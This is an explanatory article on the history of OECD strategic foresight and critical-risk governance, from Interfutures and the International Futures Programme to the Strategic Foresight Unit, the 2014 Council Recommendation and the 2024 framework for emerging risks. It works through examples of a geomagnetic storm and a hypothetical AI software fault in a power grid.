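# The OECD's International Futures Programme and its successors in strategic foresight and critical-risk governance

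## From the International Futures Programme to the Strategic Foresight Unit

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that issues analysis, standards and policy advice. In 1990 it created the International Futures Programme (IFP), an in-house group for studying long-term change and large-scale risks. The programme no longer exists, and different parts of the organisation now handle its former work on risk, on space and the oceans, and on general futures. In the 2020s some of those parts began to work together again, on new technologies and on risks that could threaten humanity as a whole.

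Member governments run the OECD by consensus. Their ambassadors sit on its Council, which ministers join once a year, and thousands of national experts meet in committees and working parties, each with its own field of policy. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, supports them. It is led by a Secretary-General and divided into departments called directorates. Angela Wilkinson points out in *The Role of the OECD in International Foresight* (2015), an insider's account, that no executive board does the strategic planning. Priorities emerge from dealings among the members, the committees and the Secretary-General's office, and then have to fit a rigid two-year budget. A foresight group has no authority over the directorates and committees, which have their own experts and work programmes, so it has to persuade them.

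Strategic foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures in order to test present decisions. A forecaster estimates what will happen, such as how large an economy will be in 2040 or how likely an event is by a given date. Someone running a foresight exercise instead takes several plausible futures and looks for where a policy would fail in each. The OECD's *Global Scenarios 2035* (Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. It begins with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change that could matter later. Scenarios combine those signs into descriptions of different worlds, and planners then design strategies that would work across a wide range of them. Visioning and backcasting start from a future that people want and work back to the steps that would lead there.

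### Interfutures and the programme of 1990

OECD futures work predates the IFP. In May 1975, at Japan's request, the organisation's ministers set up a research group called Interfutures. Andersson (2019), in *The future of the Western world*, reconstructed its history from the OECD's archives. Jacques Lesourne, a French engineer and systems analyst, directed a team of forty consultants, and the Toyota Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the German Marshall Fund paid for part of the work. The team spent its first years evaluating and rejecting computer models of the world economy, and from 1977 it turned to scenarios. One scenario combined continued high growth with social peace in the West and new export markets for poorer countries. Another combined low growth with unrest. A third described an open confrontation between the West and the developing world, brought on by protectionism on one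 side and radicalisation on the other.

Andersson argues that the project had a political purpose and that its founders wanted an answer to two rival pictures of the future. One was *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report in which the Club of Rome warned that population and industry would run into physical limits. The other was the New International Economic Order, a programme that developing countries had carried through the UN General Assembly in 1974, claiming a larger share of world industry and control over their own resources. (The Club of Rome had grown out of a 1968 OECD seminar that Alexander King, who led the organisation's science policy work, held with the consultant Erich Jantsch.) The Interfutures team concluded that growth faced no physical limits, only political and social ones, such as changing values and rigid labour markets. In Andersson's reading, the scenarios were meant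 to persuade as well as to explore, by giving governments a hopeful story about an expanding world market to tell their voters.

Wilkinson remembers the same project more kindly, as a study that identified four critical issues, among them the energy transition and changing social values, and that refuted some of the Club of Rome's arguments. Andersson has better evidence about the project's purpose, since she quotes internal drafts. Her larger claim, that Interfutures helped prepare the ground for the market reforms of the 1980s, is harder to establish, and she words it carefully, using the label "proto-neoliberal". Her claim about purpose matters more for the method, because whoever picks the scenarios decides which futures look thinkable. Wilkinson concedes this point, writing that it matters whose stories about the future people use to interpret data. Some governments criticised the project's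 line on the developing world, and a consultant on the team later recalled governments' suspicion of its long time horizon.

*International Futures Programme (IFP) publications and studies*, a page on the OECD's website, presents the IFP as the continuation of this experience and says it was created in 1990. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the same year. Wilkinson's date for the launch, the end of the 1990s, is too late, because a notice faxed on 15 June 1993 (OECD, 1993) describes a programme already running.

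The notice also describes the three parts of the early programme. The Future Studies Information Base was a computerised store of long-term studies, and officials in member countries could request searches of it. The International Futures Network consisted of people in government and business with an interest in long-term questions. The Forum for the Future held conferences and workshops. The OECD asked readers to send all enquiries to the Advisory Unit to the Secretary-General. This suggests that the Advisory Unit ran the programme, close to the head of the organisation and outside the directorates, though a postal address is weaker evidence than an organisation chart.

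Later the IFP worked mainly through projects, with governments, businesses and civil society groups taking part. Its subjects included the world economy, international air transport, the future of families, the bioeconomy, critical infrastructure and risk management. It also studied the economics of satellite services such as GPS and weather observation, and then the ocean economy. It continued to scan the horizon by collating trends from the media and other organisations' publications. The programme covered this range because it was meant to look into sectors that were not yet on anyone's agenda but might become important to member economies.

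### Where the programme's work went

The OECD says that its unit for Innovation Policies for Space and Oceans, part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, "builds upon work of the former International Futures Programme" (IFP). The unit runs the Space Forum, where the space community discusses economic questions, especially how to measure the space economy. Its section of the OECD website also hosts the archive of IFP reports.

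The risk work developed separately. The programme published its last large risk study, *Future Global Shocks*, in 2011, the same year the OECD set up its High Level Risk Forum for national risk managers.

Succession is hardest to establish for general foresight. The Strategic Foresight Unit, which does this work today, sits in the Office of the Secretary-General, much where the IFP seems to have sat in 1993. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing as members of the unit, trace a single history from the futures work of the 1960s and 1970s through the IFP to the unit. But they do not mention staff, money or a mandate passing from the programme to the unit, and they give no founding date for the unit. Wilkinson, who wrote in the period between the programme and the unit, reports that by the end of 2010 foresight had spread across the directorates, each with its own tools, and the new problem was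 how to coordinate it. This suggests that the central foresight team of the 2010s was more a response to dispersal than an heir to a closed programme. The programme and the unit are alike in subject and in their place within the OECD, but a formal succession is only an inference.

The programme's end is just as poorly documented. It was still producing studies in 2011. Wilkinson wrote about it in the past tense in the spring of 2015, which could mean that it had closed or only that she was describing finished projects. The OECD's space and oceans pages call it "former" but give no date. They also don't make clear whether the programme moved to the science directorate as a working group and closed there, or whether only its subjects and archive moved.

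### The foresight upgrade

Under Ángel Gurría, Secretary-General until 2021, the OECD set out to rebuild its central foresight capacity. In his 2014 Strategic Orientations to ministers, which Wilkinson quotes, Gurría proposed to reinforce the organisation's forecasting and foresight and to develop a "horizon scanning network" to give members a better view of threats and opportunities. That year the Global Strategy Group, a meeting of high-level national representatives, endorsed the idea that the OECD should help policymakers work out what megatrends (large, slow changes such as ageing or digitalisation) imply for their reforms.

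Two principles governed the upgrade. Foresight had to be embedded, meaning that directorates would build it into the design of policy advice from the start instead of adding a chapter on the future at the end. It also had to be exceptional, meaning that it had to produce insights that better forecasting would not. These principles conflict a little, because work that fits easily into a directorate's routine is likely to resemble what the directorate already does.

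The practical work began with consultations in the directorates. In January 2014, over 100 staff attended an exhibition of foresight methods. The upgrade team then started on coordinated horizon scanning, a "whole-of-house" system for pooling what the directorates noticed separately. The argument for pooling is that some problems fall between policy fields, so each directorate sees a part and none takes charge. Wilkinson gives the financial crisis as an example of what happens when nobody studies the links. In September 2014, the OECD tried out a foresight workshop with 30 senior policymakers in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. In November, more than 40 government foresight experts from member countries met to compare how they worked and how their governments used the results. Wilkinson was writing too early to show that any of this activity had changed policy.

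Her case for the upgrade rests on an argument about projections. The OECD publishes a great many outlooks, on the economy, agriculture, migration, skills and the environment, and most of them extend measurable trends. Their numbers look concrete, and so they give a feeling of confidence. But a projection, as she puts it, throws the past forward, and it fails exactly when the past stops being a guide: when a trend bends, or when a small change sets off large ones elsewhere. Statistical inference, probabilistic reasoning and incremental learning all assume that the ground underneath stays more or less where it was. There is a political cost as well. Governments that expect to predict first and decide afterwards have a standing excuse to wait until the evidence is in. (Wilkinson's own labels for the two attitudes, "present futures" and "futures present", change places halfway through the article,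 so the contrast is easier to follow without them.)

She does not want to abolish models. She notes that any forecast assumes a scenario, whether or not the modeller spells it out, and that an explicit set of scenarios lets people see the assumption and argue with it. The aim shifts from finding the best option under one expected future to finding one that does tolerably well under several.

Not all policy staff found this persuasive. Wilkinson reports that policy communities find scenarios and visioning easy to reject because they prize evidence and certainty, a preference she calls a "certainification culture". The objection has some merit, since a scenario about 2035 cannot be checked against data as an employment forecast eventually can. She shows that projections break down at turning points, but not that scenario users make better decisions at them. She replies that scenario work has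 its own discipline because it forces critical assumptions into the open. How far that satisfies an economist probably depends on whether the exercise revealed an assumption the economist had been making.

### How the Strategic Foresight Unit works

Duncan Cass-Beggs joined the OECD from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, in December 2016 as Counsellor for Strategic Foresight, according to the OECD's profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. He still held the post in October 2021. Rafał Kierzenkowski took over in mid-January 2023. The profile *Rafal Kierzenkowski* on the OECD's AI site describes him as an economist who had worked on the organisation's country surveys from 2007 and then as deputy chief of staff to the Secretary-General.

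In *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics*, prepared for a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, Kierzenkowski (2026) lists the unit's three budget priorities: strengthening foresight inside the OECD, supporting governments' own foresight, and applying foresight to global policy debates. Within the OECD, the unit works with individual directorates or committees to identify developments that could disrupt their fields and assess the implications for their programmes of work. It also runs exercises that cover several fields. For example, it supplies the scenario-building and collective forecasting for *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, a joint initiative on AI and biotechnology. The directorates for science and for public governance are partners in the initiative, and members oversee the results through the ordinary committees. Through the initiative,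 the unit also supports the High Level Risk Forum and an Expert Group on AI Futures.

The meeting of November 2014 grew into a standing network, the Government Foresight Community. By October 2020 its annual meeting drew over 200 practitioners from 38 countries, and the unit used it to test draft scenarios, according to the OECD's account of how it built *Global Scenarios 2035*. The OECD counted more than 700 members in April 2025 and more than 1,100 by May 2026, still from "50+" countries. Members meet by invitation in Paris each October and online each April, with seminars in between. The preliminary agenda for the online day in April 2026 listed 56 presentations, according to The Millennium Project's *Virtual OECD Government Foresight Community (GFC) Day* (2026). The network is informal and membership commits a government to nothing, so these numbers measure interest.

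A much smaller body, the Expert Group on Strategic Foresight, advises on method. Mathias Cormann, Gurría's successor, announced it on 6 February 2025, according to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand research body whose founder is a member of the group. Kierzenkowski chairs the group with Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The OECD's page *Expert Group on Strategic Foresight* lists ten members, including Denmark's tech ambassador, a foresight lead at the Finnish fund Sitra, and an adviser at the United Nations Development Programme. Their support for the unit is also informal.

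The unit's main product for governments is the *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* (OECD, 2025). It contains 25 possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050, which the OECD presents as hypothetical, not as predictions. It also sets out a five-step process that starts with challenging assumptions, continues through scenarios and stress tests, and ends with a plan of action. The approach goes back to a climate project. The OECD's (2021) report on the community's 2021 meeting described a toolkit for testing net-zero strategies over the same two decades and included a draft list of disruptions, each paired with the assumption it would overturn.

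One entry tests climate planners' assumption that countries must cut carbon dioxide emissions drastically. In it, carbon capture reaches the International Energy Agency's target volumes for 2050 fifteen years early and keeps growing. Industry would then have less to transform, but high-emission growth would also become more acceptable for several emerging economies, which could lead to more deforestation and species loss. A government that had planned only for carbon would have missed this second effect. Another entry in the 2021 list, "Authoritarianism Rising", reappears in Kierzenkowski's slides on the finished toolkit as "Rising Authoritarianism".

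The toolkit's layout partly addresses the concerns of the sceptics Wilkinson met. Each disruption is accompanied by emerging evidence and two sets of policy options. The OECD labels the options for a world in which the disruption has happened as speculative, and bases the options for today on its own research. The unit has also added indicators of megatrends and disruptions to give scenarios a quantitative basis.

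Forecasting has also returned. Kierzenkowski lists crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate the probability of an event, and AI forecasting, in which generative models quickly produce such estimates from current information. The unit treats a sudden change in a probability as a signal, alongside the level itself, so forecasting becomes a form of horizon scanning. This makes its return easier to reconcile with an upgrade that defined foresight by its difference from better forecasting.

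The unit has also studied how AI is changing foresight work. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries and published the results in *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of these users, 69% applied it to trend analysis, 63% to scenario development and 60% to horizon scanning, mostly with off-the-shelf tools and mostly to save time. Very few had built it into the whole process. In the private sector 93% of respondents thought they had the relevant skills, compared with 53% in the public sector, where rules on confidential data also hinder the use of AI. Respondents complained of invented facts, opacity and bias, and said that the tools draw on existing knowledge and struggle to look forward, which is also Wilkinson's objection to projections. The sample came from three foresight networks, so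 the results are weak evidence about government planners in general, and they concern the models of mid-2025.

Outside money pays for some of the current work, as it did for Interfutures. Switzerland and the United Kingdom support a study of gold's possible futures as a critical mineral, a hedge, and a way round sanctions. A project on the governance of techniques for cooling the Earth is part of a programme run by ARIA, the British research funding agency. Participants cover the full cost of the unit's OECD training programme for officials, and each brings a current problem from their own institution to work on.

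Getting governments to act on foresight remains difficult. In a working paper, the OECD (2023) called the distance between foresight expertise and its use in policy the "impact gap" and proposed that governments build foresight into their routine functions. The 2014 upgrade had a similar aim for the OECD itself. The unit's standing for the next few years is also less certain than its activity suggests. Support for government foresight was a priority in the OECD's budget for 2025–26. But *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for 2027–30* (2026), which sets out Cormann's priorities, does not mention foresight, whereas Gurría's priorities had given it a mandate. The omission does not necessarily mean that the work will lose support, since the paper is only twelve pages long and members were still preparing the 2027–30 budget when Cormann issued it in May 2026.

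## The High Level Risk Forum and the 2014 Recommendation on critical risks

The transfer of the OECD's risk work out of the futures programme is better documented than that of its general foresight work. In the preamble to the *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014), the OECD Council traces the ideas behind the text from an early-2000s agenda for emerging risks, through the IFP's 2011 study *Future Global Shocks*, to the High Level Risk Forum. The Council mentions no transfer of staff or money, and it does not name the IFP.

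### Future Global Shocks

In 2009, after about a decade of studying risk management, the IFP began consulting its partners about a follow-up. These talks led to an 18-month project with sponsorship from a consultancy, according to Oliver Wyman's *Future Global Shocks Causes and Pathways*. The IFP defined a global shock as an event that begins rapidly and severely disrupts at least two continents, regardless of its probability. The study is mostly about shocks that begin in one place and spread, but a shock could also strike the whole world at once, as in the OECD's example of a collision with a massive asteroid.

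It names five drivers: people, money and information move more than they used to; production systems depend on one another; traffic of all kinds passes through a few hubs, such as the big air freight airports; cities concentrate people and assets; and groupthink leads organisations to rely on unchecked assumptions. Most of these trends also make economies more efficient, so governments tend to accept the gains and overlook the new vulnerabilities.

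The project commissioned studies of pandemics, financial crises, cyber attacks and geomagnetic storms. Finyear's *Shocks to global economy to become more frequent, says OECD* mentions a fifth, on socio-economic unrest. According to the report, influenza pandemics occurred every 25 to 30 years on average, and the next pandemic virus would probably be a new influenza A. The report also described financial crises as likely to recur, though economists did not agree on their causes. A single cyber attack was unlikely to cause a global shock, but two at once might, or one that coincided with another disaster.

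It first recommended mapping and modelling complex systems to find the hubs whose failure would do the most damage. It advised modellers to test their assumptions periodically against "wild cards", improbable events with large effects. It also said that governments needed reserves, countermeasures such as drugs, better disease surveillance in poor countries, and more insurance. Insurance had covered less than a fifth of the $270 billion that natural catastrophes cost the world in 2008. The case for preparing in advance was stronger for a shock that hit many countries at once than for a national disaster because, as the OECD pointed out, countries managing their own crises can spare little help for their neighbours.

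In *OECD, Future Global Shocks*, a review of the report, Marien called it distinctive and important but complained that it mentioned a "quite long" list of potential global risks and then neglected most of them. Marien named three omissions: a huge volcanic explosion, the detonation of one or more nuclear weapons, and a rapid release of methane into the atmosphere. The complaint is fair, since a nuclear war or a very large eruption would easily meet the IFP's own definition. The project probably chose its cases because it was interested in how damage spreads through networks. A nuclear weapon illustrates this poorly because it does much of its damage directly, but that does not make it a less important risk.

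### The Forum and the legal weight of its standard

The Forum belongs to the OECD's Public Governance Committee, which deals with how governments organise themselves. Government officials attend, along with risk managers from companies, think tanks and civil society groups. Marsh McLennan, the insurance broker that owns Oliver Wyman, is a "strategic partner" of the Forum. The same corporate group therefore supported both the IFP's study and the body that came after it, one of the few concrete ties between the two.

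The Forum compares practice, drafts guidance and surveys governments. At a workshop in Oslo in September 2014, for example, participants reviewed the lessons of recent crises in Japan, New Zealand, Norway and elsewhere (Jacobzone, 2014, *Lessons from Crises and Major Events*). The Forum has no authority over governments. Although it developed the Recommendation, its parent committee had to propose the text and the Council had to adopt it, which the Council did at the ministerial meeting on 6 May 2014.

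The Council acted under Article 5(b) of the OECd's founding convention, which covers recommendations, rather than Article 5(a), which covers binding decisions. The text therefore sets out what members "should" do and attaches no penalty. Its one firm instruction requires the Public Governance Committee to monitor implementation and report to the Council within three years and regularly afterwards. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, the OECD's second monitoring report, counts 41 adherents, made up of the OECD members plus Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia.

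The Recommendation defines critical risks as the threats and hazards of greatest strategic significance, judged by their likelihood and by the national significance of the disruption they would cause. The definition covers sudden events such as earthquakes, gradual ones such as pandemics, and "steady-state" risks such as organised crime. The IFP, by contrast, had classed pandemics as rapid-onset shocks.

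### The five groups of measures, applied to a solar storm

The Recommendation has five groups of measures, each illustrated here with the example of a severe geomagnetic storm. The Council does not discuss such storms, and the facts come mainly from CENTRA Technology's *Geomagnetic Storms* (2011), a case study written for the IFP's project on behalf of the US Department of Homeland Security.

A geomagnetic storm begins when the Sun throws out a mass of plasma and magnetic field, which usually reaches the Earth in two or three days. In the Carrington Event of 1859, it took under 18 hours. The Earth's magnetic field then fluctuates and drives electric currents through long conductors, including power lines. These currents can damage the largest transformers. In March 1989 a storm shut down Quebec's grid in little over a minute. The field was changing by about 480 nanoteslas (a unit of magnetic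 field strength) a minute. CENTRA's worst reasonable case is 3,000 nanoteslas a minute, which it expected roughly once in 150 to 500 years.

Under the 2014 Recommendation, OECD members should have a national strategy that covers all hazards together, names the capabilities the country needs and assigns responsibilities. They should also appoint a national leader to align ministries, local government and business. This leader could connect the space agencies that monitor the Sun with the operators that run the power grid, which CENTRA found that members generally had no national structure to do. Governments would also trace how infrastructure sectors depend on one another. CENTRA counted eight sectors that a geomagnetic storm would disrupt directly and 20 more that would suffer if the power failed.

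The Recommendation's foresight measures are grouped under anticipation, risk assessment and financing. Governments should scan the horizon, assess all their main risks in one national exercise, and use the results in decisions. They should also estimate what a disaster would cost the budget and, as far as they can, agree beforehand on who compensates whom. Solar storms are hard to assess because the records are short. CENTRA reproduced a statistical estimate, fitted to data from 1958 to 2007, that storms above 1,600 nanoteslas occur about seven times in a million years. The Carrington Event measured about 1,760. The estimate originally came with a warning that a longer record was needed to judge whether it was reasonable.

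**Awareness and prevention.** Governments should inform the public, help businesses plan to keep operating, and combine engineering works with softer measures such as building codes and early warning. In this case the engineering works are devices that block the induced currents. After 1989 the Quebec utility spent more than 1.2 billion Canadian dollars protecting its lines. CENTRA thought protecting every high-voltage line would cost too much and recommended starting with the transformers that connect major power stations to the grid. Taking equipment off line in response to a warning is cheaper but depends on receiving the warning.

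**Crisis management.** Members should keep standard procedures for familiar emergencies and flexible resources for unfamiliar ones. They also need "sense making", the ability to work out what is happening from incomplete information. A geomagnetic storm would test crisis management across borders. In 2011 the warning network relied on an American satellite that had outlived its design life, and there was no international mechanism to pay for a replacement. After the storm, countries would compete for transformers that can cost over $10 million each and take a year or more to build. CENTRA advised governments to agree beforehand on how to allocate them, adding that a country that had spent nothing on preparation would struggle to argue for priority.

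**Transparency and learning.** Governments should disclose the assumptions in their risk analyses, review each disaster afterwards and change their plans accordingly. Assumptions matter a great deal for solar storms. GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* reports that the consultant John Kappenman thought a worst-case storm could destroy large transformers around the world and cause an outage lasting years, whereas the North American grid reliability body expected damage mainly to older transformers. A government that accepts Kappenman's estimate should probably be buying spare transformers, while one that accepts the reliability body's might reasonably not. Voters can judge either choice only if they know which estimate the government used.

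### From global shocks to national priorities

In 2011 the IFP's test was whether an event would disrupt two continents. The 2014 Recommendation instead has each government assess how likely an event is and how badly it would disrupt its own country. Even an improbable global catastrophe meets the IFP's test, but under the Recommendation governments weigh its low probability when comparing it with risks such as floods.

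Extreme geomagnetic storms are at a disadvantage in national risk rankings for two reasons. First, they are improbable. CENTRA multiplied likelihood by consequences and concluded that they were not a high risk even to the international community, though it still thought the possible damage called for some action. Second, a national ranking does not count harm to other countries unless that harm rebounds on the country doing the ranking. Suppose a disaster that happens once in 300 years would cost 20 countries $30 billion each. The expected loss is $2 billion a year for the group and $100 million for each country. A warning system costing $500 million a year would be worth buying for the group but not for any member alone. Large countries sometimes pay anyway, as the United States did for its satellite, but everyone else's protection then depends on one national budget.

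National risk rankings can include some rare catastrophes. New Zealand's national risk matrix, shown in Jacobzone's slides, covers a very large volcanic eruption and a global conflict, and its likelihood scale runs from once a year to once a millennium. For rarer events, estimates like the one for solar storms become so unreliable that a position on a matrix means little.

The Council seems to have recognised part of the difficulty. The preamble refers to global shocks and to risks that spread across borders by unforeseen pathways. Under the Recommendation, members should consider the plausibility of a risk as well as its likelihood, which leaves room for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. They should also prepare for "unknown and unexpected risks", and the text encourages global monitoring, joint training and the movement of specialised teams and supplies between countries.

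These passages only partly answer the objection, because the Council put unknown risks in the group on crisis management, while the clause on investment in prevention refers to "known hazards". Governments are therefore meant to deal with unknown risks by building up their capacity to respond. This is sensible for most shocks, since spare hospital beds and practised crisis teams are useful whatever the cause. It is much less useful against a catastrophe so large that no functioning government is left to respond. The Recommendation calls for "nurturing" cross-border work, but it creates no common fund and assigns no country a task.

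There is still a good argument for the national test, because governments answer to their own citizens and a standard based on national interest gives each government a reason to spend money. The IFP's definition identified the dangers that most needed joint action but did not assign responsibility for them.

### What the monitoring found

The OECD first checked implementation in 2016, through a Forum survey in which the governments of 34 countries assessed their own progress. The resulting report, *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, went to the Council in 2018, after the three-year deadline had passed (the OECD also calls it the "2017 Report"). It found that countries were doing well on three of the five groups, with gaps in reducing disaster risk, especially to infrastructure, and in learning from past crises. Slightly under half of the respondents said they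 had fully implemented the crisis management measures, and the rest said they had done so partially. The report also concluded that, with a few exceptions, countries could keep a disaster's local effects from spreading to the whole economy. In 2020, COVID-19 caused some of the steepest falls in trade and output since the Second World War.

The second report, *Tracking Progress*, could assess countries' preparations against a much harder test, the COVID-19 pandemic, which was a risk that governments had foreseen. Of the 27 countries that answered the questions on crisis management, 24 had a pandemic plan before COVID-19, and about two-thirds had held exercises to test theirs, according to the OECD. But most plans assumed influenza, as *Future Global Shocks* had, and some governments found them less useful against a different virus. Few plans dealt with travel restrictions or bringing citizens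 home, although international health rules cover both. Ministers took part in the exercises in only two-fifths of the countries that held them, and trade unions were the group least often invited, so planners had less chance to learn what a long lockdown would demand of nurses, drivers and supermarket staff.

Many more countries now have a national risk assessment, and publishing a risk register, which was rare in 2016, is now common. France and the United Kingdom told the OECD that the Recommendation had contributed to their national resilience strategies, and Germany cites it in its own. This is evidence that the Recommendation has influenced strategy documents, but the OECD found a clear gap in using risk assessments to decide what to invest in.

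Several practices that matter for improbable or unfamiliar risks have become rarer since 2016. Fewer governments reported supporting public research on specific emerging risks or modelling the links between different risks, even though the first report had recommended more of both. The OECD also counted fewer post-disaster reviews, although there were more disasters. The most common tools for anticipation still concentrate on the best-known risks, and international co-operation remains among the least developed and least exercised parts of crisis management. The OECD calls the declines slight, and a change in who responded could explain some of them. Still, they are all what one would expect if the objection to national ranking is right.

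*Tracking Progress*, which draws on surveys that ran until 2025, treats the 2014 Recommendation as still in force but argues for revising it. A new version could cover emerging risks, supply chains, and the benefits and dangers of new technologies more fully. The report lists artificial intelligence among the risks that governments need to understand better.

The Forum focused its 13th meeting on two challenges from the implementation report, anticipating crises and involving the whole of society in managing them. According to the OECD, delegates practised horizon scanning and discussed how AI is intensifying risks to infrastructure security. They also welcomed the OECD's *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, a new method for dealing with unfamiliar risks.

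## How the OECD extended critical-risk governance to emerging risks

Governments usually assess a risk by placing it on a grid of likelihood and impact. This works for floods, because there are records of past floods, a ministry in charge and laws that give it powers. A government may have none of these for a new risk. The OECD's *Country case study* on Ireland reports that the Department of Defence uses a grid for familiar risks but leaves emerging ones off it for lack of data, and has the responsible departments monitor them instead. The Department of Defence describes these risks as likely to emerge in the medium to long term. The OECD objects that this confuses "emerging" with "delayed", since a new risk can become critical within days.

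Governments may also lack the legal powers to manage a risk. The OECD's *Country case study* on the United States quotes a US official who listed risks "lacking existing authorities" among those that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finds hardest to manage. Agencies also assess risks by different methods, which makes it harder for them to act together on risks that span their fields.

The OECD published its Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks on 19 June 2024 to help governments manage such risks. The Framework supports the 2014 Recommendation and keeps its definition of a critical risk, but adds that an emerging one must be either new, or familiar but changing under new or unfamiliar conditions. Pandemics are a familiar risk, for example, but one caused by an engineered pathogen would be unfamiliar. DHS lists "synthetic pandemics" among its emerging risks.

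This work brought foresight and risk governance together again, although the two teams did not merge. The High Level Risk Forum's follow-up study of four countries is part of the joint initiative on global transformations that the Strategic Foresight Unit leads. Risk staff in the Public Governance Directorate wrote the study using foresight methods and with the unit's support, including comments from one of its analysts.

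### The seven steps, with a faulty AI system as the example

One risk on the OECD's lists is an AI failure that causes a disaster in a critical system. In a hypothetical example, most of a country's electricity network operators use software from one AI supplier to balance supply and demand, and a fault could make all of them misjudge demand on the same cold evening. The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* provides the outline of the steps below.

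The first step is early detection, which uses horizon scanning, expert consultation and other sources to produce a list of candidate risks. In this example, the signals might be a near miss abroad, complaints from control-room engineers, and contracts showing that one supplier serves nearly every operator. Each operator knows only its own contract, so somebody has to put the contracts together.

Officials then assess each candidate and share the result with the bodies that would have to act. For a blackout of this kind, they would have no statistics, so any estimate of frequency would be a guess. Analysts could still describe how the fault would spread, how long the power might be off and how sure they are. They would send this assessment to the energy regulator, the cybersecurity agency, hospitals and telephone companies.

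In the third step, the government compares the description with how it now manages the risk and lists the gaps in knowledge, authority and capabilities. For example, it might find that nobody outside the supplier can test the software, that the regulator can fine a network operator but not order the supplier to withdraw an update, or that the operators have let go the staff who could balance the network by hand.

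The fourth step is to recommend ways to close the gaps and rank them. A duty to keep a manual fallback would probably rank high because it would also help after a cyber attack, making it worthwhile even if the AI risk turned out to be small.

Exercises come next, before the strategic plan, because they are meant to check the gaps and the proposed remedies. The OECD wants governments to rehearse the emergence of a risk as well as the emergency that follows. An exercise might start with reports of three odd decisions by the software over a month, rather than with a citywide blackout. Participants would have to decide who investigates and who can order the operators to switch the software off. If they found that the manual fallback took six hours to start, they would change the recommendation.

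The sixth step is a strategic plan that officials can revise as they learn more. DHS planners distinguish plans for a specific scenario, plans for a condition such as a large power cut, whatever its cause, and plans for any major incident. A power-cut plan would cover much of the damage in this case, since hospitals would need generators regardless of the cause, but officials would need a scenario-specific plan to set out who may switch off the software.

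The last step, implementation, builds the plan into the ordinary processes for strategy, policy and budgets. Each measure needs a responsible body with the authority and money to carry it out, and someone has to monitor the results. The AI fault then becomes one more risk in the national system, and the government weighs it against risks such as floods when allocating funds.

### Finding risks that are not yet on a list

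Most of this procedure depends on the quality of the first list. Polchar's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* proposes a method for drawing up that list. The method begins with horizon scanning, using patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI. Patent filings can show where companies are investing before a product reaches the market. Generative AI can sort and summarise more text than a small team could read, but it has the weaknesses that foresight practitioners reported in the 2025 survey.

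The next techniques explore the developments found in the scan. In a futures wheel, participants write one development in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in a second ring. For example, the faulty network software might cause a power cut, which would disable mobile phone masts and leave people unable to call an ambulance. In cross-impact analysis, experts take a table of developments and judge for each pair whether one would make the other more or less likely. A shortage of engineers, for instance, might push operators to rely more on the software, which would reduce the demand for engineers.

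"Risk-Worlds" are scenarios for examining how risks might appear and interact in several futures. For example, a software fault would be easier to repair in a world of open trade than in one where the supplier's government blocks exports. Polchar wants analysts to understand risks "at source", by looking at the vulnerabilities and connections that produce them, while also considering ways to manage them.

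The Joint Research Centre (2024), the European Commission's science service, used a similar method. It built snapshots of future worlds from weak signals, analysed the risks in each, and identified ten clusters of risk. Exercises like these should widen a government's list of risks, but they do not establish which ones deserve funding. Participants can use a futures wheel to derive alarming consequences from almost any starting point, and they still have to judge which are plausible.

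A companion paper, *Mapping emerging critical risks* (Polchar and Santamaria, 2024), uses expert input and new analytical tools to identify risks that could shape the future. It names climate change, resource shortages, geopolitical tensions, cyber attacks and the misuse of artificial intelligence. Most governments already follow these subjects, so the list is more useful for checking how familiar risks are changing than for finding new ones. A government that looked only for misuse of artificial intelligence could also miss the network fault in the example, which would be an accident.

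### What four governments do with the risks they find

Polchar and Santamaria also wrote *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, in which the OECD compared Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States. The evidence came from documents, an online questionnaire and interviews with officials, most of them held in late 2024. For each of the seven steps, the OECD placed a country on a five-level maturity scale:

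- **Nascent:** the country has taken first, ad hoc actions.
- **Progressing:** it has put some of the measures in place.
- **Established:** all the measures are in place and form part of its general risk management.
- **Leading:** it also reviews them with metrics, which the OECD regards as the best generally possible today.
- **Pioneering:** it is already working towards what may become possible in the medium term, with new technology and more international co-operation.

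| Step | Ireland | Israel | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risks | Leading | Leading | Established to leading | Progressing |
| 2. Assess and share | Established to leading | Leading | Established | Progressing |
| 3. Find gaps in management | Established | Established | Established | Progressing to established |
| 4. Recommend and prioritise | Progressing | Established | Progressing to established | Progressing |
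| 5. Exercise | Nascent | Leading | Progressing to established | Progressing |
| 6. Plan | Insufficient data | Established | Progressing to established | Progressing |
| 7. Implement | Progressing | Established | Progressing to established | Progressing |

Ireland has the widest gap between identifying risks and dealing with them. It has two national risk assessments, one from the prime minister's department and one from the Department of Defence, with public consultation and help from Dublin City University. But the OECD found no documented exercises on emerging risks. One official asked, "How do you exercise an emerging risk?" and said that the centre of government could not see how departments did their forecasting or how expert they were.

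South Korea set up a centre for identifying new risks after a crowd crush in Itaewon, a district of Seoul, killed 159 people in October 2022. By October 2024 the centre had found 26 candidate risks, including electric vehicle fires and inland tornadoes, according to the OECD's *Country case study* on Korea. Some are too local to count as critical. The interior ministry asks agencies every six months what they have done about the recommendations, but they do not have to comply. The centre's findings are still only weakly linked to strategic plans, and the expert committee that ranks the risks has no documented criteria. The OECD warns that the committee's consensus could be groupthink, which the IFP had named in 2011 as a driver of global shocks.

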